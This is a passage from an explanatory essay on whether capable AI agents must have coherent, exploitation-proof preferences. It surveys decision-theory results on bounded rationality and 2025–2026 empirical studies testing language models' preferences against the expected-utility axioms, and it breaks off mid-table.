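Bales kept a weaker prediction, close to Grace's, that advanced systems will face some pressure towards coherence. He thought this pressure would be strongest in situations that the systems often encounter or in which someone is likely to exploit them.

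### Stronger adversaries, and waste without an exploiter

The conditions that protect people from money pumps may not protect AI systems. A shopper's inconsistencies are hard to discover because nobody can make her repeat the same month under different prices. But someone with a copy of an AI system can run it in private as often as he likes, until he finds a series of offers on which it loses money. Bales himself noted that access to a system's code could make exploitation easier.

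A small flaw can become worth exploiting when many copies of an agent share it. If the flaw costs an agent one cent per conversation, using it once isn't worth a swindler's time, but using it once on each of a million copies earns him $10,000.

That he could use fraud or force instead is only a partial answer. Both are illegal and may require him to deceive or overpower a capable system, while a money pump consists of offers the system freely accepts, so it may be the cheapest method available. But the system's owner can run the same search first, and a long series of trades that ends where it began is easy to spot in the accounts.

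Incoherence can also waste resources when there is no adversary. Suppose a road authority wants to prevent as many deaths as it can and has $20 million to spend. It approves a junction redesign that will save two lives and rejects a motorway barrier that would save ten for the same price. It is paying $10 million per life saved at the junction while refusing to pay $2 million per life on the motorway. As a result, eight more people die than if it had chosen the barrier, and nobody benefits.

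This kind of loss can occur even if none of Bales's three conditions holds. The waste arises from the authority's ordinary budgeting, so the authority doesn't need to meet someone who knows its preferences. Bales accepted that events alone can lead an agent through a bad series of choices, but argued that this justifies immunity only in the cases likely to arise naturally.

For an agent that manages large budgets, those cases could still include most of what it does. They are also the cases a developer is most likely to notice and correct, because the waste shows up in the results. An agent trained to prevent deaths would learn to compare junctions with barriers, but it might never form consistent preferences about gambles or goods it doesn't handle.

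The pressure also weakens as the agent improves. If the authority paid $10 million per life saved at junctions and could save lives with barriers for $9.9 million each, moving $20 million from junctions to barriers would save only 0.02 more lives on average. A developer would have little reason to look for a discrepancy this small, though they would have good reason to fix the first one.

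## How coherent can an agent with limited computation be?

To be exactly coherent, an agent would have to work out every logical consequence of what it knows, and no real agent has the time. A developer therefore could not remove every inconsistency from an agent. Capable agents can have only some weaker form of coherence, and whether they will look coherent depends on which form that is.

### Why exact coherence is out of reach

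Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding this rule is, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must be equally sure that it is false, so in both cases it must already know whether the digit is a 7.

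An agent has to calculate to resolve this kind of uncertainty. It can't find a digit of π by looking at the world, as it could find out how a coin landed. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950. Some later writers proposed applying the rule only once the agent has proved that A implies B, but this doesn't settle what probabilities the agent should use before it finds the proof.

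Choosing is hard too, because an expected utility is a sum over all the possible states of the world. If an agent describes each state with 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for problems with a simple structure, but no known shortcut works for all problems.

In 2018, Bossaerts and colleagues and van Rooij and colleagues argued that computational limits apply even to an agent that only acts *as if* it had calculated expected utilities. If an agent's choices match those of an expected utility maximiser in every case, the agent has solved the maximisation problem by some internal process. So if no process can solve that problem in a reasonable time, no agent's choices can match in every case.

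Bales thinks this objection is weaker than it seems. An agent can use a coarser description of the world. A description made up of 20 yes-or-no facts has only about a million possible states, and a computer can check them all, though the agent then can't respond to anything the description omits. The agent could also use a quick method that comes close to maximising expected utility, or maximise it only in the situations it is most likely to meet. Expected utility theory would then be an imperfect but useful model of the agent.

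### When choosing well breaks the axioms

For some goals, a limited agent does better if it doesn't try to satisfy the axioms. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) proves this for agents that make many decisions at once, such as an investor who trades dozens of assets. If an agent makes 98 choices between two options, the options can be listed in a few pages, but there are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible combinations.

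Camara calls a way of choosing *rational* if it maximises the expected value of a single continuous utility function on every menu of options. It is *tractable* if an algorithm can carry it out in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. This standard is generous because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use.

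Suppose an agent doesn't care which of its decisions produces a given result, as an investor may not care which asset earned her a dollar. If its choices are also rational and tractable, Camara proves that its utility function must have the form

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

The agent then makes each decision as if the others didn't exist. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have no fast solution even though a proposed answer is easy to check. Agents that do care which decision produces which result can take account of only a few connections between decisions.

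The following example, adapted from Camara's proof, shows how much an agent can lose this way. A woman will draw one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls. Before the draw, she makes 98 choices between two tickets. In choice 1, she can take a single ticket, which pays $1 if she draws ball 1, or a double ticket, which pays $1 if she draws ball 99 or 100. In choice 2, the single ticket pays $1 on ball 2, and so on up to ball 98, while the double ticket is always the same. The utility of her total winnings is their square root, so she would much rather have a good chance of $1 than a tiny chance of $98.

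If she considers each choice separately, she always takes the double ticket, because it is twice as likely to pay. Now suppose she goes through the choices in order, takes into account the tickets she already has, and ignores the choices still to come. She takes the double ticket at choice 1. At choice 2, another double ticket would raise her expected utility from 0.02 to 0.02 · √2 ≈ 0.028, but a single ticket would raise it to 0.03. She takes the single ticket, and for the same reason she takes single tickets from then on.

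| How she chooses | Tickets | Possible winnings | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each choice separately | 98 double | 2% chance of $98 | 0.198 |
| In order, counting what she has | 1 double, 97 single | 99% chance of $1 | 0.99 |

The second method, a greedy algorithm, happens to find the best possible combination here. The first method gets a fifth as much. With 9,998 choices and 10,000 balls, it would get about 2% of the best possible result.

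Camara's main theorem makes this general. It assumes that NP ⊄ P/poly, a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. There is then an objective, a function whose expected value the agent wants to be high, for which two things hold:

- For any rational and tractable way of choosing, the share of the best available payoff that it can guarantee falls to zero as the number of decisions grows. This is true even if the agent can prepare a hint in advance for menus of each length.
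- There is a tractable way of choosing that is not rational and that guarantees at least half of the best available payoff on every menu.

The proof covers many objectives, including the square root of total winnings. A tractable agent with one of these objectives can satisfy the expected utility axioms or do reasonably well, but not both.

Breaking the axioms in this way doesn't always make an agent exploitable. The greedy algorithm in effect ranks lotteries by what the first decision would achieve alone, then breaks ties by what the first two would achieve together, and so on. This ranking violates only continuity, so no series of trades can lead the agent into a sure loss. Camara also describes an agent that runs both the greedy algorithm and a rational method, then keeps whichever answer scores higher. This agent never does worse than the rational method, but its preference between two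 lotteries can depend on which other lotteries are available. Someone who controlled the available options might be able to exploit that.

The theorem applies as the number of decisions grows, since an agent can always memorise the best answers to a fixed list of menus. It also concerns worst-case guarantees, so it depends on the hardest menus. Camara's *Tractable Choice* answers the complaint that these may be rare. Suppose an algorithm needs a minute for 99% of problems and a year for the rest. A sensible agent would stop it after a minute and accept a worse answer in the remaining 1%. That agent is tractable but not rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which requires the best choice every time, so the complaint is about the standard definition of rationality.

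This reply is convincing, and it weakens the inference from capability to coherence. Training that rewarded an agent for its total results over many connected decisions would favour the greedy woman over someone whose choices satisfied the axioms exactly. An observer who knew her objective could still describe her as roughly maximising it, as Bales suggests. But an observer who tested her recorded choices against the axioms could mistake her good method for a defect.

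### Prices that no fast trader can beat

If no real agent can avoid every possible exploiter, one can ask instead whether it can avoid every exploiter with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues do this for beliefs about mathematics. Their standard, the logical induction criterion, treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market:

1. *Prices.* Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent must buy and sell at its own prices.
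2. *Proofs.* A separate process, such as a community of mathematicians, adds to a public list of proved statements each day.
3. *Traders.* A trader is a rule that takes the date and all the prices so far and gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each statement. Its orders must change gradually as the prices change.
4. *Speed.* Only efficiently computable traders count, which means that a program must be able to write the trading strategy for day n in a time polynomial in n.
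5. *Exploitation.* A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not.

The requirement that a trader's orders change gradually with the price deals with a paradox. Suppose a statement is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit whatever price the agent set. If the trader's orders must change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, it makes no trade at some price in between, and the agent can choose that price.

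To make the fifth condition exact, let W be any assignment of true and false to statements that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by day n. The value of a trader's position on day n under W is what its shares would be worth if W were correct, minus what it has paid for them. The trader exploits the agent if the set of these values, over all days and all such assignments, is bounded below but not above.

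Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 100, the trader never risks more than $50 and its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the agent. If the agent instead raises the price to $1 after 200 days, the trader's profit stops at $100. By this definition, the trader has not exploited the agent, even though the agent has lost $100 on one of the simplest facts in arithmetic.

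A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose a share is worth $1 if its statement is true, and the trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If someone then proves that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which statement is true.

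An agent meets the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet it for any process that generates proofs. Roughly, the program combines more and more traders into one, and each day searches for prices at which that combined trader would not trade.

Many good reasoning habits follow from this one condition. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the agent learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the nth digit being a 7. It also learns to recognise patterns among theorems well before the proofs appear, and its probabilities converge to values that obey the laws of probability exactly.

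But it reaches that exact coherence only as time goes to infinity, and the other results give no useful bound on how long they take to hold. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing an agent's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion, so an agent could set absurd prices for its first million days and still pass. They call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

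### From beliefs to choices

Using these probabilities to calculate expected utilities is difficult because an agent must estimate what would happen if it took options that it won't take, and it never sees those results. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this difficulty by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

In their theory, the agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses, which are simple advisers: each recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

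- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a good reason to reject it. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total reward from those tests must fall further and further below the total promised.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment, which varies from round to round, or a ticket that pays a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises that amount. Following it always pays what it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits,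 testing this hypothesis pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.5 and the sure payment. Since it must not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the ticket when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. An expected utility maximiser that treated each digit as a fair coin would choose the same way.

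Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more money than it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimation does too.

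A boundedly rational inductive agent can handle some choices that an agent with unlimited logical knowledge cannot. Suppose an agent can take $0.50 or a box, and the box contains $1 if the agent's own program takes the $0.50 and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows that it will take the $0.50, it knows that the box contains $1 and should take the box instead. If it knows that it will take the box, it knows that the box is empty and should take the $0.50. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns from experience that the box is empty whenever it takes the box, and comes to take the $0.50 almost every time.

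Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent whose guarantees cover every hypothesis computable within a given time limit must itself exceed that limit, though only slightly. Two agents with equal computing power therefore can't each be sure of learning everything the other can work out.

### Safe from people, exploitable by something stronger

A trader with more computing power than the agent can still profit at its expense. Suppose an agent sells tickets for 50 cents, each of which pays $1 if a different distant binary digit of π is 1. Traders who can't calculate those digits can't reliably profit, but one with a powerful enough computer could work them out in advance, buy only the winning tickets, and make 50 cents on each.

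So Yudkowsky's observer and the agent's critics could both be right. Yudkowsky predicted that people won't foresee a specific, damaging incoherence in a highly optimised agent, and this would hold even if a stronger system could foresee many. The prediction can also become false without any change in the agent, because people can get faster computers or use other AI systems to search for the agent's weaknesses.

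Logical induction is a candidate for the bounded version of rationality hoped for in Arbital's discussion of the theorem and the lemma, though not a close match. Its criterion covers far more trading strategies than people could ever use, but it allows an agent to make any kind of error for a finite time, including ones a child could predict. People therefore can't tell from an agent's behavior whether it satisfies the criterion, since it could do so and still look foolish for centuries, or fail to and still seem coherent to everyone who ever encounters it.

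Being able to refuse trades also makes an agent much harder to exploit. The agent in the market has to trade with everyone, but most agents can refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the kind of agent they describe can always easily identify an option that guarantees a given reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This holds however clever the other party is. The ticket seller in the example would learn from its losses that selling to this buyer earns less than refusing, even if it never learned to calculate the digits.

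This protects the agent, but only on average over the long run. The agent may lose a lot before it learns, and its total losses could keep growing as long as they grow more slowly than the number of rounds. It also learns only from losses that show up in its reward, so it won't learn to refuse a trade that gives a high reward today and does its damage years later.

### What a full theory would still need

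The largest gap is the lack of useful results about finite times. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no practical estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Without such numbers, nobody can use the theory to predict how coherent a particular AI system will be, or how much computing power exploiting it would take.

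Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use ten hours of computing time on every problem it might meet, or the right odds on a particular unproved conjecture. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues defined the ideal agent as the best program that a given machine can run. Their definition applies to a machine with fixed limits, but it shifts the difficulty from the agent to its designer, because finding the best program is usually very hard.

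A full theory would also have to cover planning. Logical inductors don't decide which questions are worth thinking about, and boundedly rational inductive agents try to get the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. A money pump works through a series of choices, so a theory of exploitation needs to include how a limited agent should look ahead. It is also an open question whether the conditions on choice can be strengthened so that the agent's beliefs become coherent in the way a logical inductor's do.

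Neither theory explains where coherent preferences would come from. Logical induction covers only beliefs. Bounded inductive rationality measures every result on a single scale from 0 to 1, which assumes that the agent can compare any two results. The woman who can't rank the Fabergé egg against her wedding album has no such scale, so the theory doesn't determine what she should learn to choose.

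## Do current AI systems have consistent preferences?

Researchers can test a language model's preferences more thoroughly than a person's, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times in fresh sessions, where it has no memory of its earlier answers. The results so far conflict on whether capable models have consistent preferences, partly because researchers count the same behaviour in different ways.

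### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed each model two at a time, labelled A and B, for it to pick one. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the options, since models sometimes favour one letter regardless of which option it labels.

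A model's repeated answers don't always agree, so the researchers fitted utilities that allow for noise. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, a gift of $10 has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

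The fitted utilities predicted comparisons not used in the fitting more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. For the largest, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% for an agent that tossed a coin for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues then offered models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model maximises expected utility, its utility for a lottery should equal the expected utility of the prizes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by probability.

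This result is surprising because the axioms do not guarantee that these two measures of preference strength will agree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured strength of preference by the gambles an agent would accept, while these utilities come from how often a model's answers vary. If an expected utility maximiser's answers never varied, this kind of test would show only the order of its preferences, not their strength.

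The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict answers to open questions as well as choices between two options, though they miss many of the open answers.

One finding fits less well with the idea that larger models are more coherent. When the researchers offered $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, the larger models' choices came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a delayed sum falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a man divides any sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. He prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which he values at $682. But he also prefers $1,500 in four years, which he values at $259, to $1,000 in three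 years, which he values at $217. After three years, the second choice will have become the same as the first, and he will prefer the $1,000. The experiment always included an immediate payment, so it did not test whether the models would reverse their preferences in this way.

The newest models in the study date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Unlike many later models, none of them works through a problem at length before answering, so the results can't be assumed to apply to the leading systems of late 2026.

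*The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023) is now only of historical interest. Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, and it scored above 0.997 on the Critical Cost Efficiency Index. But a program that always spent half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1, and the index does not test whether rewording the question changes a system's choices.

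### Making one option slightly better

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices and still fail to predict new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore tested models' preferences by changing the options. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A, called A+, to A. It should then prefer A+ to B. If it chooses B instead, its preferences form a cycle: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

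The researchers, who work with the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab (MINT), took outcomes from the earlier study and built a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. One ladder describes ten minutes of a person's happiness, from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. The researchers checked the ladders by hand and with another language model, and kept 100.

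They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, which show how often the model chose the ladder option as it improved. If the model's preferences are coherent, the curve should never fall. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation of the study, gives an example in which the fixed alternative is saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose ordinary happiness over saving the alligator less often than it chose mild happiness, and the most intense happiness less often than the next most intense.

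Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves never fell. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but they did not apply that ranking consistently when they compared each step with something else.

The share of curves that contain a circular preference may be lower than 40%, because a circle requires the model's majority choice to change, and a curve can fall without that. If a model chooses one step over the alligator in 18 trials out of 20, and the next step in 17, the curve has fallen, but the model still prefers both steps to the alligator. Ajayi and colleagues note that models usually commit strongly to one option, so many of the falls may be full reversals, but the score counts small and large falls alike. They also found that a curve that never falls closely approximated most of the data.

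The score can also be too high, because a flat curve passes. A model passes if it prefers the alligator to every degree of happiness. It also passes if it answers A to every question, because swapping the options then produces an even split at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of curves with a detectable trend, 58%. Some of its success may come from comparisons in which moving along the ladder didn't change its answer.

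The lowest score, 10.1%, may have the opposite problem. It belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, a model not trained as an assistant, and was calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, not from counting its answers. Exact ties are then very unlikely, so even a tiny fall in probability makes a curve fail. If the ladder had no effect and there were no ties, the seven values would be in the right order only once in 5,040 times, so the model was responding to the ladder.

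The models did worst on personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about these subjects in their training text. This is plausible, but the data include only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion.

This is the most up-to-date study described here, but the strongest models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026 and have since been overtaken by newer ones.

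### Testing the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested each VNM axiom separately. A model could answer A, B or "Indifferent".

- *Completeness.* The researchers asked each question twice, with the options in a different order. A model passed if it chose the same option both times.
- *Transitivity.* They compared three options in pairs. In one set, the options were a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death.
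- *Continuity.* A model chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, the model was supposed to switch from one option to the other only once.
- *Independence.* If a model preferred $30 to $20, it also had to prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered without reasoning. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality, so economists should not treat their answers as coming from stable preferences.

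The continuity and independence tests are less informative about preferences than they look. Their prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, and the continuity gamble has a higher average payout than $20 only when p is above 50%. A model can therefore pass by calculating correctly, which doesn't show that it would have coherent preferences if it had to choose its own goal.

Another experiment comes closer to showing this. Models chose between a sure sum and a gamble without being told what to aim for. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. Without reasoning, the models' choices often barely depended on the payouts.

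Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred to bet on an urn with known odds over one with unknown odds. This looks like ambiguity aversion, but the bet in the example prompt pays only if the ball is red, so a model that expected fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn to be red would make the same choice.

The models also gave higher prices for buying a mug or a notebook than for selling one. People usually do the reverse. An agent that traded at those prices could lose money by buying and selling the same mug.

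Most of the models with detailed results are small, with four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The improvement with reasoning is probably relevant to larger systems, but the particular errors may not be.

### Sensible investments and favourite letters

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models a choice between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The researchers read the probability of each letter from the internal scores of the seven models with public weights, and mostly estimated it from repeated answers for the five commercial models.

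Most of the choices made economic sense. Every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. To test continuity, the researchers gradually improved a portfolio, and every model's preference passed through a point of indifference. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 for transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so about one in seven of its preference chains were intransitive.

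The models did much worse when the options differed only in ways that should not have mattered. If A and B are the same portfolio, a model with no bias toward either letter should choose each half the time. Scores ran from 0, for a model that always picks the same letter, to 1, for an even split. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

A model's bias toward one answer letter does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal. The researchers removed this effect from most of their other tests by asking each question in both orders and combining the results. The high transitivity scores therefore describe a model's preferences after that correction, while the answer to a question asked once, in one order, still includes the letter bias.

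The last test added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. This should not affect the choice between the original two, but it changed the strength of every model's preference. The scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B). In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds between the original portfolios had changed by a factor of about 15.

Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the VNM independence axiom. A model can score badly without reversing its preference, because the score measures changes in the odds. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not.

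Every model was averse to risk, to a degree that varied by a factor of nearly four. The researchers described each model's preferences by

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Take a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. With a β of 0.003, Qwen 3 (8B) should choose the first, which it values at 7.0 against 4.6. With a β of 0.011, Ministral 3 should choose the second, which it values at 3.6 against −1.0. Both sets of preferences are coherent, but an investor who left the choice to a model would get a different portfolio depending on which one she used.

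Several of these models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, date from 2024. Claude 4.6 Sonnet is much newer, but it had to answer without reasoning first, so even its result is weak evidence of how a recent system would choose after thinking the problem through.

### Does coherence rise with capability?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. In the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model scored higher than both the smallest and the largest, with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model did with reasoning.

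Both findings could be right. The earlier study covered models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and the smallest may have struggled to understand the questions. Its outcomes also differed greatly, and a model is unlikely to choose inconsistently between outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike. The steps on a ladder are much closer together, so a small inconsistency is more likely to show. As models become more capable, they may therefore lose the obvious contradictions first and keep many of the subtler ones.

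The effects of size are also hard to separate from those of training. Developers often make a small model by training it to imitate a larger one (distillation). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this may make the smaller model's preferences more coherent, which could explain the result for the medium-sized GPT-5.4, but this is conjecture.

Larger models scored lower for coherence in the portfolio experiment, but this may be only because they have stronger preferences that can change. When the researchers added the irrelevant third portfolio, GPT-4o scored 0.301 and its smaller version 0.586. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. However, the score penalises decisiveness. A model that chose at random would keep the odds between the other two portfolios even, whatever the third was, and would get a perfect 1. Llama 3.1 (8B), which had the best score, also responded least to differences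 in value between portfolios.

The evidence that reasoning helps is better, though it has a similar weakness. In the ladder experiment, the results with and without reasoning were:

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning | Curves with a detectable trend, without reasoning | Curves with a detectable trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
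| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning improved the consistency score for five of the six models, and by a lot for the GPT-5.4 family. It also reduced the share of curves with a detectable trend for all six. Since flat curves pass the test, part of the improvement may come from models that give the same answer at every step of the ladder. Those answers could reflect a considered judgement, such as a view that saving a species outweighs any amount of one person's pleasure, but they don't show that a model can rank close options correctly.

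In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that coherence falls as intelligence rises. According to his "hot mess" theory, a very capable AI system that went wrong would behave less like a single-minded optimiser and more like a muddled organisation. His evidence was an informal survey in which colleagues ranked animals, people, institutions and AI models for intelligence and for coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

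He and other researchers tested the theory on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran each model many times on the same tasks and split its error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. If the right answer is 100, a system that always answers 110 has only bias, while one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has only variance. Both have the same average squared error. The researchers measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that came from variance. They found that this share grew as models spent longer reasoning or acting, while the effect of model size depended on the task.

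Variance and violations of the axioms are different things. A taxi passenger who pays for the same circular trip every day has intransitive preferences but shows no variance. A clerk's choices can vary a lot even if her preferences are coherent, because she sometimes presses the wrong key. So these experiments don't contradict the finding that reasoning makes a model's choices more consistent, especially since that finding concerns short questions with two possible answers. They do suggest that a capable system's mistakes on long tasks may be hard to predict, even if its preferences are coherent.

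### A preference, a role or a forced answer?

Some evidence suggests that models have preferences that don't depend on the exact wording of a question. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of unrelated software logs. The fitted utilities stayed much the same. They could also predict a model's utility for an outcome from its internal activity while it processed the outcome's description, and these predictions were better for larger models.

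But the same model can have quite different preferences if a prompt gives it a role. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Tak and colleagues found that when a prompt told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. A coherent set of answers may therefore describe the character the model is playing.

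This matters less if the model plays the same character wherever people use it. Training as an assistant seems to establish a default character, whose preferences can reasonably be used to predict what the model will do. The prediction can fail when a user, or a document the model reads, leads it to play a different character. Each character might still have coherent preferences, but the system as a whole would not.

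Further training can also change a model's default preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained the same model to adopt a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target.

The argument from exploitation predicts that capable agents will become coherent because incoherent agents lose things they value. But a model loses nothing by answering questions about kayaks and alligators inconsistently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger because the models learn from similar text. If the models' coherence also comes from that text, it is not evidence that pressure to avoid losses produced it.

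Some answers may not express a preference. Tak and colleagues reproduce Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between receiving $20 and $30. The reasoning includes the point that an AI can't receive money and guesses about what the user might be testing, and it ends with "So I should respond with Indifferent." The model then answered B, the $30. An experimenter who recorded only the letter would count this as a preference for more money.

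A model that answers A in both orders is harder to interpret. The four studies treat it differently:

| Study | How it treats a model that answers A in both orders |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Indifferent between the two options |
| Tak and colleagues | In violation of completeness |
| Buchanan and Foster | Biased towards a letter, which they measure with identical options and remove from most other tests |
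| Ajayi and colleagues | Evenly split, which passes if it happens at every step of a ladder |

Mazeika and colleagues defend their interpretation by showing that counting such answers as an even split makes utilities fit a model's other choices better. This is good evidence that the model doesn't clearly favour either option, but the model could have a preferential gap, like the woman who can't rank the Fabergé egg against her wedding album. A forced choice between A and B can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

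The measure of completeness doesn't settle this either. It rates a model's preferences as more complete if the model chooses more decisively. But the completeness axiom allows indifference, so an agent can hesitate over many pairs of options and still satisfy it. An agent with many gaps in its preferences can also look decisive if it resolves each gap the same way every time.

Thornley's test for a gap is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent then prefers it. The ladders make this possible. Suppose three models compare the seven steps of a ladder with the same alternative, and each answers the question equally often in both orders. They might choose the ladder option this often:

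| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
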